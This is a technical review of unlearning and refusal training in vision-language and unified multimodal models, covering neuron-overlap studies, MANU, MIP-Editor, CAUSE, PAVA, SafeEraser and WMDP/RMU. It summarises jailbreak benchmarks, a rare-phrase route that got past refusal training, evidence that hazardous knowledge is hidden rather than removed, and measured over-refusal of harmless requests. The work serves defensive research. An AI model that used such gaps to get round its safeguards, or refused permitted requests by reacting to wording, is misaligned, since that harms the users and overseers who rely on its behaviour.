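The most direct measurement comes from *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (June 2026), which used three kinds of question about the same fact. For example, if the fact is which country Angora rabbits come from, the text question names the animal without showing a picture. The image question shows a photograph and asks about "the rabbit in the photo". The paired question shows the photograph and names the animal.

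For each kind of question, the researchers scored every feed-forward neuron in the language model by its direct contribution to the answer, using the method Pan and colleagues developed for captions. They then kept the *k* highest-scoring neurons, for *k* = 50, 100 and 1,000, which gave them a text set, an image set and a paired set of each size.

In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the text and image sets was only 0.018 at *k* = 50 and 0.022 at *k* = 1,000. The overlap between the image and paired sets was about 0.93, so once a photograph was present, adding the name made little difference to which neurons contributed most. The text and image sets overlapped more in Qwen-VL, another vision-language model, at about 0.3.

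In InstructBLIP, the text neurons were also mostly in deeper layers and the image neurons in shallower ones. In LLaVA and Qwen-VL, both kinds were mostly in deeper layers. The separation between the routes therefore seems to depend partly on how a model connects its image encoder to its language model.

### Counting the neurons that remain

These figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a developer switched off only the neurons that appear in both the text set and the image set. The study does not define its overlap measure, but there are two natural readings. If 0.022 is the share of each list that also appears in the other, then 22 of the 1,000 neurons are shared. If it is Jaccard similarity, *J*, the number of shared neurons is

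$$s = \frac{2kJ}{1+J} = \frac{2 \times 1{,}000 \times 0.022}{1.022} \approx 43$$

| Model | Neurons listed per route | Shared | Remaining on each route |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50 | 1–2 | 48–49 |
| InstructBLIP | 1,000 | 22–43 | 957–978 |
| Qwen-VL | 1,000 | 300–460 | 540–700 |

Two random sets of 1,000 neurons from a language model of InstructBLIP's size would share about three. So the model does have some neurons that serve both routes, but switching them off would leave more than 95% of the neurons listed for each route untouched.

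This count does not show that the fact survives, because neurons contribute unequally. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the correct answer's logit is 2 points above the next-best answer's on both routes. If the shared neurons contribute 3 points of that lead when the question gives a name, but only 0.5 when it shows a photograph, switching them off would remove the fact from the text route but not the image route, even though the same number of neurons would remain on both. Neurons outside the lists also contribute, as do effects through later layers.

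A high-scoring neuron may also have little to do with the fact. For the Angora rabbit, the top text neuron in LLaVA promoted words such as "country", "nations" and "USA", which would help with any question about countries. The top image neuron in InstructBLIP promoted "hole" and "golf". For the fact that the common yellowthroat is a New World warbler, the selected text neuron promoted words beginning with "war".

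### What editing the two sets achieved

The researchers used the neuron sets to change facts rather than remove them. Their method, DECODE, adds a learned offset to the output vectors of the top 20 neurons on each route in InstructBLIP, and the top 40 in the other two models. It trains one set of offsets on text questions and another on image questions. Training rewards the new answer and penalises changes to the model's other predictions.

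An earlier neuron-editing method, FiNE, produced the new answer in InstructBLIP for 86.5% of questions with a picture but only 68.3% of text questions. DECODE raised these figures to 91.7% and 96.3%. In LLaVA, FiNE reached 97.0% and 92.7%, and DECODE did slightly better on text and worse on pictures. Neither method was very precise. After DECODE's edits, the similarity between InstructBLIP's old and new answers to unrelated questions was about 0.46, where 1 means no change.

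Editing only the image neurons also changed most answers to text questions, which fits poorly with the idea that the image and text routes are fully separate. In InstructBLIP, where the two sets of neurons had almost none in common, the edited model gave the new answer to 84.0% of questions with a picture and 86.7% of text questions. In LLaVA, the figures were 88.5% and 63.9%. A neuron can evidently be active on a route without being among its top contributors, and a large enough offset gives it new influence there.

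Removing a fact is probably harder than changing one. A change succeeds when a few neurons push strongly enough towards the new answer, even if the old fact is still in the network. Removal has to eliminate everything that supports the old answer.

### A benchmark of invented people

Most work on removal concerns privacy, since people may ask a company to delete information about them from its model. *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench* (2024) introduced the benchmark that most of these studies use. It contains profiles of 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities. Each profile has a portrait, facts such as birthplace and occupation, and at least 14 questions. Half of the 20,754 questions come with the portrait and half are text only. The questions are multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank or free-response.

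Researchers first fine-tune a model on the profiles, then try to make it forget 5%, 10% or 15% of the invented people. The other invented people form the retain set, and questions about the celebrities test whether unlearning has damaged older knowledge. A further set of questions, with new wording and images of the forgotten people from different angles, checks that the model has not merely stopped responding to particular inputs. Because the people are invented, researchers know exactly when and how the model learned about them.

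The benchmark's first results already pointed to a problem with separate routes. Models forgot unevenly across image and text questions when the unlearning method ignored modality, and changing the type of input used for unlearning did not fix this.

### Pruning neurons with MANU

Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by removing neurons. Their method, MANU, works as follows:

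1. It runs the forget and retain sets through the model, both with pictures and as text alone, and records activations in the feed-forward layers of the language model and the image encoder.
2. It gives each neuron four importance scores on each set and adds them up.
3. It divides the total for the forget set by the total for the retain set.
4. It sets the weights of the highest-ranking neurons to zero, usually the top 2%.

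The simplest of the four scores compares a neuron's average absolute activation on questions with pictures, *Z*_multi, with its average on text questions, *Z*_text:

$$I_{\text{abs}} = \frac{|Z_{\text{multi}} - Z_{\text{text}}|}{Z_{\text{multi}} + Z_{\text{text}}}$$

Two others make the same kind of comparison, using how often the neuron is clearly active and the sum of its squared activations. The last measures how much its activation varies.

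This is an odd way to find concept neurons. A neuron that averages 3 on picture questions and 1 on text questions scores 0.5 on the formula above, while one that averages 3 on both kinds of question scores zero. A neuron that responded equally to a person's face and name would get zero on three of the four scores. It could still rank highly if its activation varied much more on the forget set than on the retain set, but MANU mainly selects neurons that favour one kind of input.

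Liu and colleagues found that after existing methods removed facts using image-and-text questions, models could often still answer questions about the same facts from text alone. For example, gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the correct answers less likely, worked well on questions with portraits but much less well on questions that gave only the name. Liu and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of input activate different neurons, which fits the small overlap in InstructBLIP.

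MANU removed knowledge more evenly, but it didn't remove very much. In LLaVA, with 5% of the people in the forget set, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about them fell from 51.7% to 41.3%, averaged over both kinds of input, while accuracy on the retain set fell from 46.1% to 43.4%. Pruning more neurons made the method less selective. With 10% of the people in the forget set, pruning 10% of the neurons reduced accuracy from 49.2% to 34.8% on the forget set and from 46.7% to 34.2% on the retain set.

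### Chains of neurons

MANU scores each neuron separately, although information about a person passes through many layers before the model answers. Li, Li and colleagues therefore developed MIP-Editor, which looks for chains of neurons that influence the answer together (*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2025; presented at AAAI 2026).

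MIP-Editor builds one chain through the language model for text and another through the image encoder for pictures. It starts in the first layer, tries each neuron and keeps the one with the highest score. In the next layer it scores each candidate together with the neurons already in the chain, and so on to the last layer. For text, the score is

$$\mathrm{IGI} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \tilde{w}_n \sum_{k=1}^{m} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\tilde{\mathbf{w}}\right)}{\partial w_l}$$

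Here *w̃*ₙ is the normal activation of the chain's neuron in layer *n*, *N* is the number of layers so far, and *F* is the probability of the correct answer. The method raises all the activations from near zero to their normal values in *m* steps and adds up the gradients at each step. This is less crude than the single gradient that Schwettmann and colleagues used for captions, because it does not assume the effect is linear. The score for pictures squares the gradients, so it measures how sensitive the answer is to a neuron but does not distinguish neurons that support the answer from those that oppose it.

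After switching off the neurons in both chains, MIP-Editor retrains only those neurons. For a question about a forgotten person, the training pushes the model's internal state **h** at one layer towards a random target:

$$\mathbf{v} = \lambda \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \mathbf{u}$$

The vector **u** is a random unit vector, and λ sets the size of the target. This is meant to give later layers a state that no longer identifies the person. Training on the retain set keeps the internal state close to the original and reinforces the correct answers.

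In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the forgotten people fell from 39.2% to 4.8% with images and from 49.6% to 9.6% with text. These scores seem too low for forgetting alone, because a model that had never learned the facts would sometimes guess the right option. The 4.8% score suggests that Qwen either avoids the right answers or gives unusable ones. On the retain set, accuracy rose from 37.7% to 58.2% with images, probably because of the extra training, but fell from 47.2% to 36.8% with text. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell much less in LLaVA, from 56.8% to 38.4% with images and from 50.4% to 36.8% with text.

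Li and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately in the Qwen model. With only the image chain, accuracy on forgotten people was 32.0% from images and stayed at 49.6% from text. With only the text chain, it was 36.0% from images and 41.6% from text. Using both chains worked far better than either result suggests. But when they left out the redirection of internal states, accuracy from images was 43.6%, higher than before unlearning. As with the image generators, finding and switching off neurons achieved little without retraining.

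### Following a fact on both routes

After unlearning, a model may seem to have lost a fact when asked with an image but still give it when asked in text, or the reverse, and an average score can hide the difference. UMU-Bench checks for this by testing the same knowledge in both forms. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the benchmark as an extension of MLLMU-Bench with 653 profiles.

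In *CAUSE*, Li, Tan and colleagues (November 2026) used UMU-Bench to compare several methods in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table shows how often the model filled in a blank correctly after each method tried to remove 5% of the profiles. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. CMJU trains on both kinds of question and coordinates the updates.

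| Method | Forgotten people, with image (%) | Forgotten people, text only (%) | Retained people, with image (%) | Retained people, text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 74 | 89.6 | 70.8 |
| Gradient difference, images only | 36 | 70 | 46.3 | 67.3 |
| Gradient difference, images and text | 32 | 28 | 40.1 | 33.0 |
| MANU | 70 | 66 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| MIP-Editor | 40 | 40 | 42.4 | 36.2 |
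| CMJU | 38 | 36 | 60.8 | 52.7 |
| CAUSE | 14 | 20 | 82.3 | 63.5 |

Training a model to forget people using questions with images eliminated more than half of its correct answers to such questions, but almost none of its correct answers to text questions. Adding text questions to the training fixed this imbalance, but the model then forgot the people it was meant to retain nearly as badly as those it was meant to forget. The two neuron-based methods, MIP-Editor and MANU, were also hardly selective in this comparison. MIP-Editor reduced accuracy on questions with images by 48 percentage points for the people to be forgotten and 47 points for those to be retained. MANU reduced it by 18 and 19 points.

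Researchers often get better results from their own method than from others. The scores for forgotten people also move in steps of two points, which suggests only about 50 questions per column. But MANU also performed poorly in the MIP-Editor experiments on LLaVA, where it reduced accuracy on forgotten people by only 0.8 points with images and 1.6 points with text.

CAUSE performs best in the table, and it does not try to find neurons for a fact. Its name stands for context-anchored unlearning via state editing. The method leaves all of the model's original weights unchanged and adds a small learned correction to the internal state **h** in selected layers:

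$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\mathbf{h}AB$$

The matrices *A* and *B* contain the learned weights, the rank *r* limits how complex the correction can be, and α sets its strength. The correction begins at the last token of the question and continues while the model writes the answer. Image and text questions must both pass through this point, so the same correction can act on either, even if they take separate routes to it.

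CAUSE also tries to lower the model's confidence in a fact only to about what it is when the question hides the person's identity. For example, if the model gives "Munich" a probability of 80% for a named person and 5% for an unidentified one (both numbers invented), the target is roughly 5%. This target is sensible because forcing the probability lower could itself reveal that the model has learned the answer and is suppressing it. During training, CAUSE gives more weight to whichever route, photograph or name, has been harder to suppress.

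Li and colleagues tested whether 149 individual facts could still be recovered by photograph or by name after removal. About 30 (20.1%) were still recoverable by at least one route, but only about nine (6.0%) by both. A developer who tested only one route would have missed some of the other 21. Without the extra weight for the harder route, about 52 facts remained recoverable.

CAUSE suppresses knowledge without removing it, because it leaves the original weights unchanged. It is useful evidence that two routes to a fact can share a point near the answer where a developer can intervene on both. But a developer can block the answer there without finding where the model stores the fact.

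### Separate layers for faces and names

PAVA, a method from August 2026, tries to edit the fact closer to where the model stores it. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Identity Lives*, started with causal tracing, which measures what happens when researchers restore part of a model's normal activity:

1. They asked LLaVA about a person and recorded its activations and its confidence in the right answer.
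2. They swapped the portrait or the name for someone else's, so that the model lost the right answer.
3. They put the original activations back into one component and measured how much confidence returned.

Ko and colleagues restored feed-forward activations at the name or image tokens, where the model is identifying the person. This helped most in layers 0 to 5 for names and layers 7 to 12 for faces. The June study found LLaVA's top neurons in deep layers for both routes, but it measured a later stage, scoring neurons at the last token, just before the model answers.

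A layer could be important in this test because it passes information on without storing any. To check, Ko and colleagues copied weights from the model that had learned the profiles into the original model, which had not. Copying only the feed-forward weights produced about 80% of the improvement from copying both feed-forward and attention weights, while copying only the attention weights produced 58%. The gains were largest in layers 8 to 15. This is stronger evidence of storage than activation scores, but it locates the facts only by layer, and each layer contains thousands of neurons.

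PAVA retrains only a quarter of the feed-forward layers, chosen by causal tracing. It lowers the probability of correct answers about the forgotten people while training the model to describe their hair, clothes and surroundings as before. On MLLMU-Bench questions with images, this reduced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 84% to 36% for forgotten people and from 83.4% to 74.9% for retained people. When Ko and colleagues doubled the number of people to forget, accuracy for forgotten people fell only from 89% to 73%.

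The results depended heavily on which layers were retrained. Retraining the same number of random layers left the model able to answer only 0.7% of questions about either group correctly, so it had damaged the model in general. Retraining attention layers instead reduced correct answers about the people the model was meant to forget only to 74%.

Ko and colleagues then unlearned the text route and afterwards the image route, using different layers of LLaVA for each. In the image step, correct image answers about forgotten people fell from 72% to 38%, while correct text answers about retained people ended at 34%, close to the original 36%. Retraining the whole language model twice left 64% of the image answers and halved the correct text answers about retained people. Unlearning each route in its own layers therefore did less damage. The results do not include text answers about forgotten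 people after the image step, so it is unclear whether the text route stayed blocked.

Some facts can come back when a model learns about related people. Ko and colleagues retrained unlearned versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 10% to 30% of the forgotten people and tested them on the rest. The share of correct answers rose by an average of 2.3 percentage points in models unlearned with PAVA and 19.7 in those unlearned with gradient ascent. This is encouraging for PAVA, although Ko and colleagues say that the test does not certify removal.

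### From invented people to technical knowledge

It is doubtful that these results carry over to dual-use knowledge. Ko and colleagues warn that invented profiles may look more localised than facts a model has learned from many web pages. They taught the models about these invented people through LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the weights, so everything the models knew about them came from one compact update. A model learns chemistry throughout training, so no such update contains that knowledge.

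The invented profiles may also exaggerate how separate the two routes are. The benchmarks include portrait questions and name questions with the same answers, and a model could memorise these as two unrelated facts. For a real celebrity, the training data probably pairs the face with the name many times. The model might then link a photograph to the name, and the name to the same knowledge it draws on for text questions.

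Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, provide some evidence on this with UNLINK-VL, a benchmark of 250 real people, places, films and other things that two model families already recognised by both name and picture. They unlearned facts using either text alone or text with images, and tested both routes with different pictures. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B after applying negative preference optimisation (NPO), the strongest of their four methods at forgetting, to all of the model's weights.

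| Data used for unlearning | Correct with image (%) | Correct from text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 85.1 |
| Text only | 71.0 | 49.8 |
| Text and images | 45.2 | 62.9 |

Unlearning with images reduced text accuracy by about a quarter. On UMU-Bench, a similar use of NPO reduced text accuracy only from 74% to 68%. The difference fits the idea that a model connects a real person's face and name more closely than an invented person's, but the two experiments also used different models and training data. Even for familiar things, each kind of unlearning worked clearly better when the model was tested with the same type of input, image or text, than with the other.

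The comparison gives little evidence that older facts are always harder to suppress. NPO roughly halved accuracy on the route used for unlearning in both experiments. However, the model in UNLINK-VL could still reach many facts indirectly. After unlearning with images, it correctly answered 53.8% of reworded image questions, and 50.7% of questions that required combining two facts, compared with 66.9% before unlearning. Its accuracy on related knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 80.8% to 66.1%.

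Indirect access is likely to be a bigger problem for technical knowledge than for facts about people. A model that has lost one step of a chemical process might reconstruct it from other chemistry, whereas a person's birthplace is an arbitrary fact that it cannot work out from general principles. Technical questions also don't always depend on recognising a single thing, like a face or a name. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) points out that even existing benchmarks for people do not jointly test whether a model can identify someone from separate observations and put the pieces back together.

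The methods for finding neurons are also difficult to apply to procedures, because they start from a known answer such as "Munich". A procedure has many steps and possible wordings, so there may be no single word for which to calculate a neuron's contribution. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* acknowledges that its experiments on facts may not fully cover procedural knowledge or multi-step reasoning, where knowledge is more distributed.

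## Unlearning in text and what remains in images

When researchers made vision-language models forget facts about people, the facts often stayed accessible through the other modality. The result seems to be different for harmful requests. Models trained on text alone to stop giving harmful answers also gave far fewer of them when requests included images. But when another group took a model that can both write and draw and trained it to refuse in writing, it could still draw what it had learned to refuse.

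Both experiments show how easily a developer could misjudge an intervention after testing only one kind of input or output. This matters for concept neurons, although neither experiment looked for neurons.

### Text training that carried over to images

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reasoned that because text and images reach the language model in the same form, training it not to produce harmful answers might work for requests in either. They tested this on two 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA, training only small additions to the language model's weights and keeping the image encoder and connector fixed.

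Training minimised a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.5\,\ell_{\text{harm}} + \ell_{\text{refuse}} + \ell_{\text{normal}}$$

The first term, ℓ_harm, is large when the model gives harmful answers a low probability. It has a minus sign, so training makes these answers less likely. The second term is large when the model gives a refusal a low probability, so training makes refusals to harmful requests more likely. The third term penalises changes to the model's answers to ordinary questions. A model could therefore do well on this objective by learning to refuse, without losing any knowledge.

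Chakraborty and colleagues used three baselines, all trained on images paired with text. One applied the same unlearning method to FigStep, a small set of harmful requests. The other two used ordinary fine-tuning to teach the model to refuse, one with FigStep and the other with JailbreakV, a larger and more varied set. The table shows how often Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, flagged the model's answers as harmful on two sets of attacks that use images.

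| Training | LLaVA-1.5, Jailbreak in Pieces (%) | LLaVA-1.5, miniJailbreakV (%) | LLaVA-1.6, Jailbreak in Pieces (%) | LLaVA-1.6, miniJailbreakV (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 37.5 | 54.9 | 40.7 |
| Unlearning, text only | 7.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Unlearning, FigStep | 28.5 | 21.0 | 26.8 | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuning, FigStep | 61.1 | 38.2 | 53.3 | 39.2 |
| Fine-tuning, JailbreakV | 7.9 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

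Three volunteers, who did not know which model wrote each answer, saw a similar improvement. They judged 92% of LLaVA-1.5's answers to Jailbreak in Pieces harmful before text-only unlearning and 7.7% afterwards. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures stayed at about 68%. Text-only unlearning took 2.2 hours, compared with 14.7 hours for unlearning with images.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment shows that varied text data can protect against requests with images. It doesn't establish their conclusion that adding images brings no benefit, because their text and image training sets differed in content as well as modality. They acknowledge that the image sets covered fewer kinds of harm, and fine-tuning on the more varied image set did nearly as well as text-only unlearning.

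The tests may also have been too easy. According to *VLSBench* (2024), the written question in many safety tests already reveals what is dangerous about the image, so a model can refuse without using the image. *VLSBench* contains about 2,200 image-text pairs that avoid this problem. Safety training that included images worked better on these pairs than training on text alone.

### Does image training carry over to text?

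*One Modality to Forget Them All* repeated the text-only experiment on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, which connect images to the language model in different ways. It also tested whether training on images carries over to text. Training on text reduced harmful responses to requests in images to below 5% in all three models. The results of training on images varied more between models. Llama Guard still classified 13.9% of LLaVA's responses to text requests as unsafe, compared with 9.7% for IDEFICS and 2.8% for InstructBLIP.

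The researchers also trained different parts of each model on images. Training only the image encoder or only the connector had no effect on text requests. Training affected text requests only when it included the language model, which suggests that an intervention meant to work on both images and text should target the language model.

Text generally seems to work better than images as training material for unlearning. *Words Before Pixels* found that forget sets made up mostly or partly of text suppressed unsafe answers better than image-only sets. Combining text with image-text pairs gave the best balance between forgetting and keeping other abilities.

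However, *One Modality to Forget Them All* contains two signs that the effect is shallow. In LLaVA, text training cut harmful responses to image requests from 86% to 1%, but the model's internal representations of harmful images barely changed. Their similarity to the originals was 0.95, where 1 means no change. The model had probably kept most of its knowledge of these images and mainly changed its responses. This evidence is only suggestive, because an overall similarity score can miss a small change that matters.

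The other sign is that harmful responses returned when the researchers presented requests in a wider range of visual forms. Between 58% and 69% of responses no longer contained a standard refusal phrase, but this overstates the problem because it includes gibberish. Llama Guard classified 16% to 39% of the responses as unsafe, but it missed about three-quarters of the unsafe responses that human raters had identified after unlearning. The true rate of harmful responses is therefore uncertain, though clearly well above zero.

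The researchers improved these results by training only the parts of the language model that most strongly linked the two modalities. When LLaVA was trained on images, this selection reduced its unsafe responses to text from 13.9% to 1.4%. This somewhat supports the idea that localisation helps an intervention reach both routes. But the selected parts were half of the trainable attention modules, which is far coarser than a set of neurons. The researchers also used whichever share of the modules worked best for each model, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

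### Facts show the opposite pattern

For facts about real people, places and films, training with images carries over to text questions better than text-only training carries over to questions with images. In the UNLINK-VL experiments, Liu and colleagues compared how much each kind of training reduced correct answers, relative to the original model. With text-only training, the reduction was an average of 21.2 percentage points smaller on questions with images than on text questions. Training with images had a smaller effect on text questions than on questions with images, but the gap was 12.2 points. The same pattern appeared in a version of the model four times larger.

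Refusals do not always carry over from text to images either, so the difference cannot be explained simply by saying that refusing is a behaviour and facts are knowledge. Liu and colleagues also trained models to refuse questions about the targets with answers such as "I don't know". When they did this using text alone, correct answers to text questions fell from 85.1% to 52.9%, while correct answers to questions with images fell only from 82.6% to 72.6%.

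A more likely explanation is that many language models have already learned to recognise harmful requests as a broad category. Further training can strengthen the model's existing response, which almost any request that seems harmful will trigger. Refusing questions about 250 particular things is harder to transfer from text to images, because the model has to identify each thing in the photograph and connect it to the name it learned to avoid. If this explanation is right, knowledge of a specific hazardous technique may behave more like facts about those 250 things than like harmful requests in general.

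Research on the internals of these models also suggests that refusal depends heavily on text. *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (Li, Yao et al., 2025) found layers that distinguish harmful from harmless text and respond strongly to harmful text. The same layers stayed largely inactive when the harmful content was in an image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) studied ten vision-language models and found that refusal depended mostly on neurons identified using text.

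### Drawing what the model cannot describe

All of these models answer in text. Some newer models, called unified multimodal models, can also generate images. *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025) found that such models can often draw something accurately from memory but fail to describe it. The paper named the problem after aphasia, a loss of the ability to produce or understand language.

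In their first example, they asked the version of ChatGPT available in August 2025 to draw nine well-known film posters and, in separate conversations, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the items on a checklist of details, while the descriptions failed 45%. Some descriptions included characters who do not appear on the poster.

OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's design, so Aerni and colleagues ran controlled experiments on two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. Each combines a language model with components that convert images into the language model's internal form and back. The researchers trained only the language model, so anything the system learned had to be stored there.

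In one experiment, researchers trained the models to draw 600 invented people from their names. Each portrait had a different combination of eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories. The models then drew the right features, but when they were asked multiple-choice questions about the same features, their accuracy was only about a third as high and barely better than guessing.

A second experiment tested whether the models had just memorised whole pictures. The researchers made up a word for each of several shapes, positions, colours and background patterns, then trained the models on 80% of the possible combinations. The models could also draw most of the remaining combinations correctly, so they had learned to draw what each word described. But they often couldn't say what the words meant. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its pictures, but answered fewer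 than 25% of the written questions about position correctly, which is worse than guessing.

The models were trained to go from a name to a picture but never from a name to a description. Aerni and colleagues compare this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". The gap may therefore depend on how a model learned something, and training on both tasks might narrow it.

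These results show that a search for concept neurons based only on written answers could miss hazardous knowledge that the model can express in a diagram. Suppose a researcher had looked for the neurons that helped Janus-Pro write an invented person's eye colour. The model could hardly answer that question, so the search would have found little of use, even though the same language model held enough information to draw the eyes correctly.

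### Refusing in text and still drawing

In a final experiment, Aerni and colleagues tested whether this gap could undermine a safeguard. They used pictures of feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe images. They first taught Janus-Pro to associate a rare phrase with these pictures, then trained it on text alone to refuse requests for pictures of feet.

The model refused 89% of direct requests but only 24% of requests that used the rare phrase. When the researchers tested its drawing separately from its written replies, it could still produce the pictures, so refusal training had changed what it wrote without reducing its ability to draw.

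The drawing test is the stronger evidence, because the refusal training did not include the rare phrase and a text-only model might have failed to refuse it too. The refusal rates varied considerably between the three training runs, and the experiment covered only one concept in one model. The researchers also trained the model to refuse, not to unlearn anything. Aerni and colleagues warn that unlearning aimed only at written descriptions could have the same weakness, but they did not test this.

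### Why both results can hold

LLaVA accepts requests as text or images but answers only in text, so when Chakraborty and colleagues changed which text the model was likely to produce, this affected both kinds of request. Janus-Pro can also generate images. Its refusal training rewarded written refusals but did nothing to discourage the images themselves. Training the text output could have changed the image output, because both depend on the same language model, but in this case it did not.

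However, a shared output is not enough. Liu and colleagues also tested models that answer only in text, and their text training carried over poorly to images. The MANU paper reports the opposite failure, in which models unlearned with images and text but still gave facts in response to text alone. For an intervention on one type of input to work on another, the model probably also has to treat the two inputs as requests for the same thing.

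The effects of ablation might transfer from text to drawing better than those of refusal training. If a neuron in Janus-Pro's language model helps the model both write about an object and draw it, switching the neuron off should weaken both abilities. Refusal training can leave such a neuron unchanged. Aerni and colleagues did not examine neurons, so this remains untested.

Whichever method a developer uses, a refusal is poor evidence that knowledge has been removed, because a model can refuse in the same words whether or not it knows the answer. A wrong answer to a neutral question is somewhat better evidence, but text-only models can also give wrong answers when the knowledge is only suppressed.

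### Separating forgetting from refusing too much

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *SafeEraser*, built a benchmark for unlearning harmful knowledge in vision-language models. It has 3,000 images, of which 2,400 are harmful and 600 are ordinary. The harmful images cover six categories, each with ten keywords and 40 images per keyword. The benchmark also contains 28,800 pairs of questions and answers, divided equally into three sets:

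- **The forget set** pairs harmful images with questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B originally answered in a harmful way.
- **The retain set** asks harmless questions about the same keywords and about what the harmful images show. A model should still be able to describe a picture even if it no longer gives harmful advice about it.
- **The prompt decouple set** asks the questions from the forget set about harmless images. A model should answer these, because the wording alone does not make the request harmful.

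The last set measures what Chen and colleagues call over-forgetting. A question such as "How do I make this?" could accompany a picture of a weapon or a loaf of bread. If a model refuses in both cases, it has learned to avoid the question regardless of the picture.

The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Gradient ascent and gradient difference are the methods researchers tried on invented people. Preference optimisation trains the model to refuse harmful questions. In the last two rows, Chen and colleagues also trained the model to answer the questions in the prompt decouple set.

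| Method | Harmful answers to new questions (%) | Refusals of those questions (%) | Score on general tests | Refusals with harmless images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 10.4 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.3 | 100.0 |
| Gradient difference | 1.6 | 0.0 | 26.1 | 100.0 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.1 | 100.0 | 63.7 | 100.0 |
| Gradient difference + decoupling | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50.7 | 28.0 |
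| Preference optimisation + decoupling | 0.2 | 99.7 | 64.4 | 30.3 |

Every method does well in the first column, but gradient ascent ruined the model, which also scored zero for answer quality on the retain set. Gradient difference likewise produced meaningless replies to harmful questions instead of refusals. The last column apparently counts such replies as refusals too, since it is otherwise hard to explain how a model that refused no harmful questions refused every harmless one.

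Preference optimisation eliminated nearly all harmful answers and barely changed the score on general tests, so a developer who ran only the usual tests would have seen no problem. Yet the model refused every question from the forget set even when the image was harmless. It had learned to respond to the wording, much as one would expect from *VLSBench*.

Decoupling reduced these refusals to about 30%, and results for the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA were similar. That rate would still be a serious problem for dual-use subjects, where legitimate and harmful requests are often harder to tell apart than the harmful and safe images Chen and colleagues used. When the researchers tripled the weight on forgetting in gradient difference and cut the weights on the other two training terms by two-thirds, the model again refused every question with a harmless image.

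*SafeEraser* separates forgetting from over-refusal better than a harmfulness score alone, but it doesn't show that a model has lost knowledge. It measures whether answers are harmful and whether the model refuses, not whether the model can still state the relevant facts. Preference optimisation directly trains the model to refuse, so we would expect its near-zero rate of harmful answers even if the model had kept all the knowledge.

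### No hazardous-knowledge test with images

A search in December 2026 found no benchmark that tests unlearning with hazardous technical questions posed through images. *One Modality to Forget Them All* also reports that WMDP has no multimodal equivalent. The closest match from 2026 is in *Visual Exclusivity Attacks* (2026), which pairs harmful requests with real technical images in 440 test items, some of them on chemical and biological weapons. These items measure whether models comply with the requests rather than how much hazardous knowledge they have.

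A suitable benchmark would test the same knowledge with a picture and with a written name, and would score correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. For models that can draw, it would also need to test whether information missing from the written answers still appears in diagrams. Like WMDP, it could use questions about safer, related knowledge.

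## Hazardous cybersecurity and biology knowledge after unlearning

There is no benchmark of hazardous technical questions posed through images, so the evidence on removing such knowledge comes from text-only models. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly lowered models' WMDP scores to near the 25% expected from guessing. But in 2026, two Anthropic researchers examined 23 unlearned models and found that most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge without removing it.

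### Scrambling the internal state

Li and colleagues built WMDP and published an unlearning method alongside it. They named the first version CUT (Contrastive Unlearn Tuning) and the revised version RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). RMU trains the model to scramble its internal state at one layer when it processes hazardous text, which leaves later layers with little usable information. It does not search for the neurons that hold a piece of knowledge.

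The training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} - c\,\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_{\text{new}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

Here **h**_new is a token's state at the chosen layer during training, and **h**_old is its state in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector **u** is a fixed random direction, and *c* sets how far the states should move along it. The first term pulls every token of hazardous text towards the same long, meaningless vector. If it succeeded completely, the next layer would receive the same vector for "virus" as for "the". The second term, with weight α, keeps the model's states on other text close to their original values.

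Li and colleagues collected biology papers and GitHub passages about hacking for the forget set, and used Wikipedia articles for the retain set. They did not train on the WMDP questions. They also did not try to unlearn chemistry knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general abilities.

The table gives their results for three open models. The models are now old, but RMU is still a standard baseline for newer methods.

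| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
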